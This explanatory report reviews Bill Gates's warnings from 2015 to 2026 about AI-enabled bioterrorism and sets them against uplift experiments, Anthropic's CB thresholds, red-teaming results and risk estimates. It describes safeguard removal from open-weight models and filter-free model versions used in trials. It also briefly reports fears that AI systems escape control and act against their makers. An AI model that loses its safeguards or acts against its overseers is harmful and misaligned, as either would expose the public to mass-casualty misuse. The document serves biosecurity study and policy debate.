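# Bill Gates on AI-enabled bioterrorism and pandemic risk

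## What Gates has said about pandemics, bioterrorism and AI, 2015 to 2026

Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft and chairs the Gates Foundation, one of the largest private funders of global health. Since 2015 he has warned that the world is badly prepared for a pandemic. For most of that time he treated a deliberate attack as one of several ways a pandemic might start, but in January 2026 he began to rank an attack that a small group prepares with the help of artificial intelligence above a natural outbreak. He has repeated this warning all year in essays and interviews.

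Bioterrorism is the deliberate release of a disease-causing organism or toxin by a person or group other than a state. NDTV's *Bill Gates Warns AI Could Be Used To Develop Bioterrorism Weapons* notes that biological weapons can also harm animals and agriculture. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download, run and modify. Gates usually calls such models "open source" or "open". Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests, such as trained refusals, filters and monitoring of use. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep its safeguards in place, but someone who has downloaded the parameters can remove the safeguards. Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Much of Gates's recent argument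 depends on uplift being large, because a model that adds little to what a search engine provides would give a would-be attacker little extra help.

### A pandemic from any source, 2015 to 2022

Gates first put his warning to a wide audience at the 2015 TED conference in Vancouver, towards the end of the Ebola epidemic in West Africa (World Economic Forum, 2020). He said that if anything killed more than 10 million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be a highly infectious virus: "Not missiles, but microbes." As evidence he cited the response to Ebola, which had killed about 10,000 people. The world had had no group of epidemiologists or medical team ready to go, and case reports came in on paper. He attributed the limited spread to the work of health workers, the nature of the virus (it does not travel through the air, and most patients are bedridden by the time they are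 contagious) and luck in how few cities it reached. He then showed a model in which an airborne virus like the 1918 influenza kills more than 30 million people.

In Rev's *Bill Gates TED Talk Transcript from 2015*, Gates mentions bioterrorism once, saying that the source of a virus "could be a natural epidemic like Ebola or it could be bio-terrorism". His proposed remedies would apply in either case. He asked for stronger health systems in poor countries, a medical reserve corps that could draw on military logistics, "germ games" to rehearse a response, and more research on vaccines and diagnostics.

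He said more about deliberately caused epidemics in February 2017, when he spoke to defence and foreign-policy officials in Germany. In his prepared text, *Munich Security Conference* (Gates, 2017), he said that the next epidemic "could originate on the computer screen of a terrorist" who used genetic engineering to recreate or alter a dangerous virus. Fortune (2017), relaying the Washington Post's account, quoted him as saying in the speech itself that the next epidemic "has a good chance of originating on a computer screen". That is a stronger claim, so anyone who cites the speech as a forecast should say which version they mean. In both versions the computer is a tool for genetic engineering, and AI plays no part in the prepared text.

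Gates also said in Munich that most of the measures that protect people against a natural pandemic are "the same things we must prepare for an intentional biological attack". He therefore did not need to rank the two dangers, and a government that accepts this can build vaccines, laboratories and surveillance without first deciding how likely terrorists are to succeed. He cited epidemiologists who thought a fast-moving airborne pathogen could kill more than 30 million people in under a year, and who saw a reasonable probability of such an outbreak within 10 to 15 years, "by a quirk of nature or at the hand of a terrorist". He said preparing adequately worldwide would cost an estimated $3.4 billion a year, compared with projected losses of up to $570 billion a year from a pandemic. He wanted new vaccines in 90 days or less, when developing and licensing one typically took up to ten years.

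COVID-19 arrived less than three years later. In 2022 Gates returned to TED to speak about how to make COVID the last pandemic, according to TED's *Wellbeing*. That year he also published a book, *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, which proposed creating the team he had found missing in 2015. He called it GERM, for Global Epidemic Response and Mobilization. It would have about 3,000 full-time specialists working under the World Health Organization, at a cost of roughly $1 billion a year. They would watch for outbreaks, raise the alarm, help governments contain the disease in its first weeks, and run drills to find weak points in national plans. The reasoning in the Munich speech also applies to GERM, because its staff would do much the same work whether the pathogen came from an animal or a laboratory.

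### The 2023 essay and its one sentence on bioterrorism

In the summer of 2023, more than half a year after ChatGPT's public release, Gates set out his view of AI's dangers in an essay on his website. TIME's *Why Bill Gates Isn’t Too Worried About the Risks of AI*, published the same day, accurately lists five risks from the essay, none of them biological: deepfakes and misinformation, cyberattacks, lost jobs, bias and fabrication, and harm to students' learning.

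The full text of *The risks of AI are real but manageable* mentions biological weapons in one sentence, in the part on cyberattacks. Gates was responding to people who wanted a temporary halt to new AI development. He argued that a halt would be a mistake because cybercriminals would not stop making new tools, and neither would people "who want to use AI to design nuclear weapons and bioterror attacks". Efforts to stop them therefore had to continue at the same pace. Near the end, he added that companies should keep the technology out of the hands of criminals and terrorists, but he did not say what terrorists might do with it. Gates had thus connected AI with bioterrorism by July 2023, but he used the connection as a reason to continue AI development and did not analyze it separately.

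Gates gave the same reasons for calm about every risk in the essay. People had managed the risks of new technology before. The first car crash happened soon after the first cars appeared, and people responded with speed limits, safety standards and licences instead of banning cars. He also expected AI to help counter the problems it causes. Intel had built a deepfake detector, and security teams could use AI to find flaws before criminals did. He thought governments could also adapt old laws and add new ones, as they had when fraud moved online.

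Gates did not apply these ideas to biological weapons, and they fit poorly there. Road safety improved because each crash killed few people and the survivors could learn from it. A society might not get many chances to learn from engineered pandemics. The comparison with software security has a similar weakness. A company can fix a software flaw and send out the fix quickly, but Gates's most ambitious target for a vaccine, in his Munich speech, was 90 days, and doses would still have to be made and distributed to billions of people. Laws fit somewhat better because they can restrict who obtains dangerous materials as well as punish misuse. The closest he came to a fitting precedent was his suggestion of a global body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he had in mind an arms race in cyberweapons between states.

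Gates limited the essay to risks "that are already present or soon will be" and explicitly set aside the longer-term question of a "super AI" with goals of its own. Fortune (2023) reported that he was "dismissing fears the technology could destroy humanity", which is not quite what he wrote, since he had called those questions profound and postponed them.

Others in the field were already more worried about biology. By November 2023, some American officials and leading AI companies were increasingly concerned that language models could help people develop biological weapons, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*. When Gates later became alarmed, he moved closer to a view that parts of the industry had held for more than two years.

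### Two worries draw together, 2024 and 2025

For most of 2024, Gates kept talking about pandemics as he had before. Fortune (2024) reported in September that he feared a major war and another pandemic, and that he thought the world had learned "way less than I would expect, sadly" from COVID-19.

Gates returned to the link with AI in December of that year, this time as a risk in its own right, in a review of *The Coming Wave*. The book, on AI and biotechnology, is by Mustafa Suleyman, who helped build the AI company DeepMind and now leads Microsoft's AI division. Slashdot's *Bill Gates Recommends Four Books That 'Make Sense of the World'* dates the recommendation to that month and quotes Gates as saying he recommended the book to heads of state. BroBible's *Bill Gates Identifies The ‘Three Main Risks’* quotes the review at length. In it, Gates named three risks: economic disruption, the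 difficulty of aligning AI systems with human values, and AI's potential to make a "bad actor" more capable of "conducting cyber-attacks, creating biological weapons, even compromising national security". He wrote that this last risk led to the biggest challenge of the time, which he and Suleyman call containment, meaning how to limit the dangers of these technologies while keeping their benefits. He still described himself as an optimist.

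In February 2025, Gates still listed bioterrorism and AI as separate dangers. In a conversation with Patrick Collison at the Computer History Museum, he said young people should fear nuclear war, "a super bad bioterrorism event", a failure to shape AI properly, and political polarisation (Fortune, 2025).

### 2026: an attack ranks above a natural outbreak

Gates connected pandemics, bioterrorism and AI in his annual letter of 9 January 2026. He recalled the TED talk and said that proper preparation would have dramatically reduced the suffering from COVID-19. He wrote that the world now faced "an even greater risk than a naturally caused pandemic", which was that a non-government group might use "open source AI tools" to design a biological weapon. The full letter, reproduced in Fortune (Pringle, 2026, *Read Bill Gates’s 2026 annual letter in full*), contains nothing more on the subject and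 gives no probability, death toll or evidence.

The sentence also doesn't define "greater risk." It could mean that an AI-assisted attack is more likely than a natural pandemic in a given year, or that it is less likely but so much deadlier that the expected loss is larger. The first reading is a bold claim about how often such attacks will happen, given that natural pandemics recur, while the second requires only a small chance of a very large catastrophe. Evidence against one reading may not count against the other.

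It is also unclear which AI tools he meant. "Design" suggests specialised software that proposes new molecules or genetic sequences, which is mostly useful to people who already know some biology. A general chatbot poses a different problem because it might help someone with little training do work they otherwise could not. Gates has since raised both problems. In August he told GeekWire, a technology news site, that governments should require monitoring of any model that can design new molecules, and in his essay that month he worried about criminals "with very limited skills".

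The January warning was a small part of a letter on other subjects. Gates wrote that he was most upset that deaths of children under five had risen from 4.6 million in 2024 to 4.8 million in 2025, which he blamed on reduced aid from rich countries. He titled the letter "Optimism with Footnotes", and the last footnote covered both misuse of AI and job losses. But he called misuse by bad actors and disruption of the job market the two big challenges of the next decade, and bioterrorism was the only form of misuse he described. GeekWire reasonably took bioterrorism to be his top concern about AI.

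By late summer Gates was less optimistic. On 26 August he published an essay headed "The turbulent AI era is here" on a page titled *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026). It ran to nearly 6,000 words, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). In it he said AI would be either the greatest equaliser ever invented or "the worst source of injustice". Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026) found the warning striking from a man it called "long one of technology's leading optimists".

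Biology is one of several topics in the essay. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) highlighted stunted child development, emboldened criminals and vanishing jobs, with bioweapons falling under the second. In *Guest essay*, an abridged republication, Gates conceded a point that sceptics often make, that information about bombs, bioweapons and computer viruses was online long before AI entered the mainstream. But he argued that AI would make it much easier "to not only get this information but act on it". Finding information was never the main obstacle for an untrained person, because laboratory work also takes tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing. Gates was in effect predicting that AI would provide uplift by helping to supply that knowledge.

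He also turned against two positions he had held in 2023. Precedent had been his main reason for calm, and he had expected AI's effect on work to be smaller than the Industrial Revolution's but certainly "as big as the introduction of the PC". In August 2026 he called analogies with past innovations misleading. In early December, in *My open letter to Congress about AI*, he dismissed the comparison with personal computers and the internet as "totally misleading".

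Gates also reversed his position on slowing AI development. In 2023 he cited would-be bioterrorists as a reason not to pause. In the August essay he wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI down worldwide, though he did not expect one because "geopolitical and economic incentives are pushing too hard" (quoted in Slashdot's *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development*). The two positions can be reconciled, because the pause he rejected in 2023 would have bound law-abiding developers while criminals carried on, whereas a global slowdown would also delay the tools criminals rely on. Even so, his view of who gains from fast progress had changed. He now wrote that cyberattackers were getting new capabilities faster than defenders could fix the weaknesses.

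### Why he spoke out

One of the reasons Gates has given for the change is the pace of the technology. He told CNN's Anderson Cooper that models had grown more powerful faster than he expected, and that they were "now capable of causing cyberattack risk, bioterrorism risk, psychosocial risk", as quoted by Slashdot. He was "kind of shocked" that nobody had set exact criteria for reviewing the models or decided what actions to take in response.

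He told GeekWire that the essay grew out of a more specific realisation. For years, he said, people in AI had named danger points at which companies would pause and reflect before continuing. These included the points at which AI made bioweapons easier to build, made cyberattacks easier, or led to emotional dependence on machines, mass job losses or loss of control over the technology. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said, and almost nobody was saying so aloud. He went further in a September conversation with the journalist Ezra Klein. *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026) reports him as saying that AI had crossed the danger thresholds for biology and cyberattacks early in the year, and that leaving the industry to regulate itself was "insane".

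Silence inside the companies was another reason. "I know they're all worried," Gates told GeekWire about the people who run them, and the only exception he made among those he knew was Elon Musk. He said employees who admit the downsides are told they are hurting the company's public relations while it tries to raise trillions of dollars. His account has some value because few outsiders have his access to these people. But it is still private testimony about executives' anxiety, and it doesn't show whether their models can help someone make a weapon.

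The last item on the list is government inaction. An executive order in June had asked companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing before release. Gates said "the whole thing seems so empty to me" and wanted to know what threshold the testers were examining and what would happen if a model crossed it.

His language grew starker in the autumn. Osmonbekov's *'A billion deaths'* (2026) quoted him calling AI "the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near", and took the death toll in its title from him. At a Financial Times summit on 4 November, he described misuse as the most urgent risk, whether the attacker makes a biological weapon or exploits weak computer security, according to 凤凰网's *盖茨批评特朗普政府* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the newspaper's coverage. He was especially concerned about open models, which developers can use for free and whose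 safeguards and monitoring they can remove. He said a biological incident involving AI could do far more damage than COVID-19, and accused the White House of blocking international progress by failing to act.

### Misuse by people and loss of control

In every version of Gates's biological warning since 2023, a person wants to cause an outbreak and AI makes that person more capable. He has also expressed a second fear, on a different timetable, that AI systems might escape human control and act against their makers.

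In the 2023 essay, Gates left loss of control for later. In the December 2024 review, he listed it as a separate risk alongside bad actors. By August 2026, he told GeekWire, he was no longer convinced that the problem was "many years from now", as he had once expected. He pointed to a podcast interview with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, who had said that developers understand less and less of what happens inside their systems as the systems grow more capable, and that sufficiently advanced models could end up working against them. Gates wrote in the August essay that AI systems "already occasionally act in ways their designers didn't intend". At the November summit, 凤凰网 reports, he said that models getting out of control would become a serious concern in the near future, possibly with releases already on the way.

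The fears of misuse and loss of control call for different evidence. Evidence about misuse would show whether people with harmful aims do better with a model than without it, and whether they can get one that will not refuse them. Loss of control depends on how AI systems behave when nobody has asked them to do harm. A perfectly obedient open-weight model would remove the danger of losing control but not the danger of misuse, because it would also obey a terrorist. Some remedies address both dangers, such as the outside audits of new models that Gates called for in November, but the ban on removing a model's monitoring that he described to GeekWire is aimed at misuse.

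Gates has continued to emphasize misuse even as he has grown more worried about controlling AI. *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'* (Faisal, 2026) describes his December letter as a warning about human bad actors gaining capabilities that only major nations used to have, rather than about machines turning against humanity.

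## What experiments show about AI help with biological weapons

Gates made his most specific claim about misuse to Ezra Klein in September 2026. According to Constantin's account of the interview, he said, "We crossed the bio threshold early this year." Osmonbekov quotes a stronger version from the same conversation, in which Gates said that AI's "ability to empower a bioterrorist to kill hundreds of millions" already exists. Gates warned of AI-enabled bioterrorism again in his December letter to Congress. Nobody can test such a claim directly, so the evidence comes from exams, a laboratory trial with harmless materials, and exercises in which experts grade plans that people wrote with a model's help.

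### What "threshold" could mean

AI companies and governments set capability thresholds in advance to mark the level of ability at which stricter protections are supposed to apply. Gates did not say whose threshold he meant. If he meant the danger point he had mentioned to GeekWire, at which AI makes bioweapons easier to build, almost any measurable help would meet it. The version he gave Klein is much harder to meet because it includes a death toll.

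Anthropic publishes two thresholds for how much its Claude models could help with chemical and biological weapons. They appear in the *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), the report on the model's tests that was issued with it. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use a known kind of weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whose knowledge is now the main barrier to developing novel weapons, so that a well-funded team would no longer have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

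Gates has made both kinds of claim. His August essay worried about criminals "with very limited skills", which is something like CB-1. But when he explained the threshold to Klein, he said that designing a new pathogen used to take the resources of a nation state and that small groups can now do it, perhaps producing something "worse than smallpox", which is much closer to CB-2. The difference matters because Anthropic treats its recent models as if they had reached CB-1 but has concluded that they fall short of CB-2.

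### Tests of knowledge

The best-known exam is the 2025 Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of them with images, written and reviewed by virology experts. The questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, and they exclude explicitly hazardous material.

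The test's format makes high scores difficult. Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker must identify all the true ones. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16, and a ten-statement question about one time in a thousand. Human experts averaged 22.1%. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except AI models and colleagues.

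The leading model of early 2025 already outperformed 94% of the virologists, even on questions in their own specialities (cited in Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Newer models score well above the expert average. Anthropic reports 58% for Claude Mythos 5.1, 59% for Mythos 5 and 55% for Claude Opus 5. On an older implementation of the same test, Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5, 59% to 56%, so I would read nothing into gaps of a few points between models, but their lead over the experts is too large to dismiss in that way.

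Models therefore do better than most virologists on written tests of this kind of problem. Zhang and colleagues tested whether untrained people can make use of that ability. They gave novices eight sets of biology tasks on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had only the internet, while others could also use several leading models of 2025. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four task sets with expert scores, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

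This is a large effect, though the written and multiple-choice results come from only ten people, who alternated between working with AI and without it. Another 47 did the coding tasks, and no one in the study did laboratory work. Some participants had experience testing language models, which most people lack. Even so, the models alone often outscored the novices using them. The novices weren't getting all the help the models could provide, so practice might widen the effect.

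### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a real laboratory whether AI helps novices do biology work. Earlier studies with human participants, including a 2024 exercise by RAND researchers, had mostly dealt with planning on paper and finding information. Hong's team recruited 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 76 people in the comparison group could use the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

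The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

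The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. In the full group, Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any single task either.

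The trial's failure to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, because so few participants finished. The team had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the comparison group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. With the actual number of finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success.

The more detailed results suggest a modest benefit. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the comparison group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group also completed the step in 21 of the 22 steps into which the team divided the work. A statistical model that pools all the tasks estimates a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose that analysis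 after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but the upper end of the range makes a tenfold gain very unlikely for these models when used by people like the participants.

### Why the exam and the laboratory disagree

Experts write exam questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice at a bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it properly, and judge whether the model's answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues saw signs of this difficulty. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, people with access to the models became less confident in them, while people without access became more convinced that the models would have helped.

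Tacit knowledge, the usual explanation for why information alone is not enough, explains less here than one might expect. Growing cells supposedly takes hands-on training, yet the novices did far better at it than the team had predicted, even without AI. Assembling DNA was harder, and the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These are mistakes of knowledge that a better model could avoid. I think this is the strongest reason not to treat a result from the summer of 2025 as a measure of what models can do in December 2026. Hong and colleagues also warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case.

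The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker. The organisers supplied an equipped laboratory, simplified parts of the work and split it into separate tasks. Even a participant who finished every task would not have shown that they could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project.

### Newer models and trained users

Anthropic has run controlled trials with later models, but these tested written work rather than laboratory work. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes one in which participants wrote laboratory protocols and graders counted the critical failures. Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 5.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6 for Opus 4.6, and nobody produced a complete protocol. *Section 2* also reports a trial of catastrophic scenarios, in which graders judged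 that no plan both depended heavily on the model's help and was likely to succeed. Newer models tended to produce fewer errors, though Opus 4.6 did worse than the older Opus 4.5.

Another approach is red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model and rate what they get. Anthropic uses a scale from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts in the world could provide. Biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning it provides specific information that saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. They rated the scenarios they developed with the model as largely feasible. No expert has yet given any model a 4.

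The reports suggest that these reviewers' expertise mattered. The model made order-of-magnitude errors, presented guesses as figures, and dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Users who knew how to challenge it caught the mistakes, while others kept them in their work. Anthropic also asked some of its own science fellows, who were not weapons specialists, to design a new or enhanced agent. Graders rated their plans only marginally feasible.

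A defensive exercise gave more worrying evidence of what trained people can do with AI outside their own field. Anthropic paired biologists with specialists in using AI and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of general microbiologists from those of plant-disease specialists. Seven of the nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but this was their own opinion, as there was no comparison group without AI.

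In a similar exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5 (system card, quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). However, the graders did not expect the plans to work, and scored no report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

The evidence for uplift is stronger for people with some scientific training than for complete beginners, which fits poorly with Gates's picture of a criminal with very limited skills. This offers little reassurance, though, because many more people have a biology degree than specialize in weapons.

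### Anthropic's own verdicts

Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having reached CB-1, the threshold for known weapons, and did the same with Claude Opus 5.5 later in September. This is a precaution, because the company says it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the threshold. It therefore applies the matching protections, including filters that check conversations in real time and security against theft of the model. It considers the remaining risk of catastrophe low but not negligible. Gates can fairly cite Anthropic as a company that takes the danger seriously, but Anthropic has not stated as fact that a beginner can now build a weapon.

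Gates's date is also hard to match to anything Anthropic has published. Zhang and colleagues note that the company placed Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections in 2025, partly because its own trials had shown notable uplift. If that was when the threshold was crossed, it happened before the year Gates names.

Anthropic has judged each time that its models do not cross the CB-2 threshold, which covers novel weapons, but its confidence has varied. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It was firmer about Mythos 5.1, citing the model's weak new ideas, poor strategic judgement and errors that take expertise to catch. In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either.

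The threshold has changed. *CB Threat Models* summarises an earlier definition, which covered significant help to expert-backed teams in causing damage far beyond that of COVID-19. By August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed an updated threshold, and the September wording depends on whether a model can replace a rare specialist. A model could help a great deal without replacing a specialist. Gates's remark about hundreds of millions of deaths is closer to the older wording, so the newer verdicts bear less directly on it than they seem to.

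Outside reviewers have mostly accepted the conclusions but doubted the method. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but objects that the decision may depend on fewer than ten experts and that no independent body checked it. It also estimates that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources on one automated design test, which could make the model look weaker than it is. Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion about Mythos 5.2, but asks what score would have met the threshold and is not convinced that these methods would catch a sudden jump in capability in advance.

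Good evidence supports the claim that AI makes some of the work towards a biological weapon easier for some people. The claim that small groups can now design a pathogen worse than smallpox goes beyond the public evidence, and both Anthropic and its outside reviewers lean against it. None of these experiments measured whether anyone could produce and release a pathogen on a scale that would kill hundreds of millions of people. The AI industry's leaders are more cautious in public than Gates, describing as a possibility what he says has already happened. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports an open letter in which Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others wrote of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode".

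### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic's judgement that the risk is low depends on safeguards that work only while the company controls the model. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, but organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Developers cannot restrict an open-weight model in this way. Harvard's Belfer Center lists models outside corporate safety systems among the things that can weaken the remaining physical barriers to misuse, such as the need for laboratories, equipment and trained staff.

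The human trials relied mainly on closed models, but their results are also relevant to open ones. Hong and colleagues switched the safety filters off, and Anthropic's red-teamers generally used a version of Mythos 5.1 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. An equally capable open-weight model with its safeguards removed should give roughly the same help. Safeguards did not hold people back much in Zhang and colleagues' study either, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse.

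Gates's argument therefore depends on how far open models trail closed ones. If the lag is about a year, the best open models of December 2026 are somewhat better than those in Hong's trial, where the benefit to novices was modest at most. Gates's warning would then be premature for open models, even if it were right for the most advanced closed ones. But a lag would only delay the danger. Anthropic already believes that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help a well-resourced attacker, and once an open-weight model matches it, no company will be able to withdraw that help.

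## How likely and how deadly an attack might be

The danger depends on how much help a model gives, how many people try to start an epidemic, how often they succeed and how many die when they do. Laboratory trials can't measure the last three, but Gates has still put numbers on the danger. In August 2026 he said that bioterrorism was about fifty times as great a risk as a natural pandemic, and a month later that AI could cause a billion deaths.

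### A billion deaths

In an interview for NBC's *Meet the Press*, broadcast on 27 September, Gates said that AI has enough power to "drive events that, you know, cause a billion deaths" (Scribner, 2026, *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*). He added that it was "pretty hard to get to 100%", but that no weapon had ever matched "people with ill intent using the latest AI tools". The quoted remarks don't support the article's opening claim that Gates can see a future in which AI wipes out humanity, since he said it would be hard to kill everyone.

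Gates was describing what AI could do, and he gave no probability or date. The "events" might not be biological, because he also worries about cyberattacks. He said "hundreds of millions" when he spoke to Klein specifically about bioterrorists, so that figure is fairer to compare with the evidence on biology.

Both figures are far outside modern experience. The influenza pandemic of 1918 and 1919 killed 30 to 50 million people, according to Fortune (2015), out of a world population of about 1.8 billion. A billion deaths today would be roughly one person in eight, or four to seven times the share that died then. Disease has killed on that scale before. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, but medieval Europe had no vaccines, antibiotics or germ theory.

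Before his Munich speech in 2017, Gates told the Telegraph that deliberately caused epidemics "would be the largest of all", as Vice reported. He said someone using nuclear weapons would probably stop after killing 100 million people, but "Smallpox won't stop." A contagious disease keeps spreading after the attack, so a small group could in principle cause harm far out of proportion to its size. This also makes the toll hard to predict, because the number of deaths depends on how soon doctors notice the outbreak, how people behave and how fast a vaccine arrives. Gates's older figure of 30 million deaths came from disease modelling, but Scribner reports no model or study behind the figure of a billion.

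### Fifty times the risk of a natural pandemic

The other number comes from interviews that accompanied Gates's August essay. Tech Brew paraphrases him as believing that the risk of bioterrorism is about 50 times higher than that of a natural pandemic. The paraphrase doesn't include a time period, a minimum size of attack or a source for the multiple, and the claim's credibility depends almost entirely on what "risk" means.

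Gates ranked the two dangers this way long before chatbots, although the multiple of fifty seems to be new. "Bioterrorism is a much larger risk than a pandemic," he told Knapton (2017) of the Telegraph before a speech in London that April. Three months earlier, he had said it was "very hard to rate the probability of bio-terrorism" but called the potential damage "very, very huge", according to Business Insider's *Bill Gates warns that a new kind of terrorism could be coming*.

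If Gates means that pandemic-scale attacks will happen fifty times as often as natural pandemics, his own estimate of the natural risk implies that terrorists would start between one and two pandemics every year. In January 2025 he put the chance of a natural pandemic in the next four years at "somewhere between 10 and 15%", according to Fortune (2025), which is equivalent to 2.6% to 4% a year. Fifty times that is 130% to 200%, which is impossible as a probability and so has to be read as a yearly rate.

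Using a lower base rate hardly makes the claim more plausible. In a 2021 paper in the journal PNAS, Marco Marani and colleagues used records of epidemics since 1600 to estimate that one as severe as COVID-19 has about a 2% chance of occurring in any year. Fifty times that rate would be one such attack a year on average. No terrorist has ever caused a pandemic, so the claim is not credible as a statement about frequency. The claim might hold for biological incidents of every size, but that would count a poisoned letter and a global outbreak as one event each.

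Gates's 2017 remarks were mostly about severity, which suggests he may be comparing expected deaths, meaning the chance of an event multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The World Health Organization estimated that COVID-19 led to about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. A 2% yearly chance of 15 million deaths is an expected 300,000 deaths a year, and fifty times that is 15 million a year.

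That baseline is too low because some natural pandemics are much worse than COVID-19. Marani and colleagues estimate the yearly chance of a pandemic on the scale of 1918 at between 0.3% and 1.9%, depending on the period. Adjusted for today's population, even the low estimate of deaths in 1918 is nearly 140 million. If pandemics of that size account for 0.3 of the 2 percentage points, the expected natural loss rises to about 670,000 deaths a year. Bioterrorism would then have to cause about 33 million expected deaths a year to be fifty times worse. The table shows how likely an attack of a given size would have to be on each baseline.

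| Deaths in one attack | Yearly chance needed if natural pandemics resemble COVID-19 | Yearly chance needed if some resemble 1918 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 50% | more than 100% |
| 100 million | 15% | 33% |
| 300 million | 5% | 11% |
| 1 billion | 1.5% | 3.3% |

Gates's multiple of fifty is therefore far-fetched for the 30-million-death attack he described in 2017. It is arithmetically possible for an attack that kills a billion people, but only if the chance of such an attack is 1.5% to 3.3% every year, or 14% to 29% over a decade.

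The claim is easiest to defend as a comparison of the very worst cases. Natural pandemics that kill a billion people must be extremely rare, so an attack that deadly could be fifty times as likely and still improbable. Marani's team extended their curve far beyond the data and estimated that a natural disease capable of killing everyone would appear about once in 12,000 years. One that killed a billion people would be more frequent. Fifty times the once-in-12,000-years rate is about 0.4% a year, so Gates would have to believe that the yearly chance of a billion-death attack is at least roughly that high. Nobody has the data to check this figure, but it doesn't conflict with anything known. If this is what he meant, "fifty times the risk of a natural pandemic" is misleading, because most listeners will think of something like COVID-19.

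### What forecasters expect

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, published a survey on language models and biological risk. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. This category is wider than bioterrorism because it includes epidemics caused by states or careless laboratories.

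The median expert put the chance of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose fivefold, to 1.5%, if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. It fell back to 0.4% if governments and companies also tightened controls on models and on orders for custom DNA.

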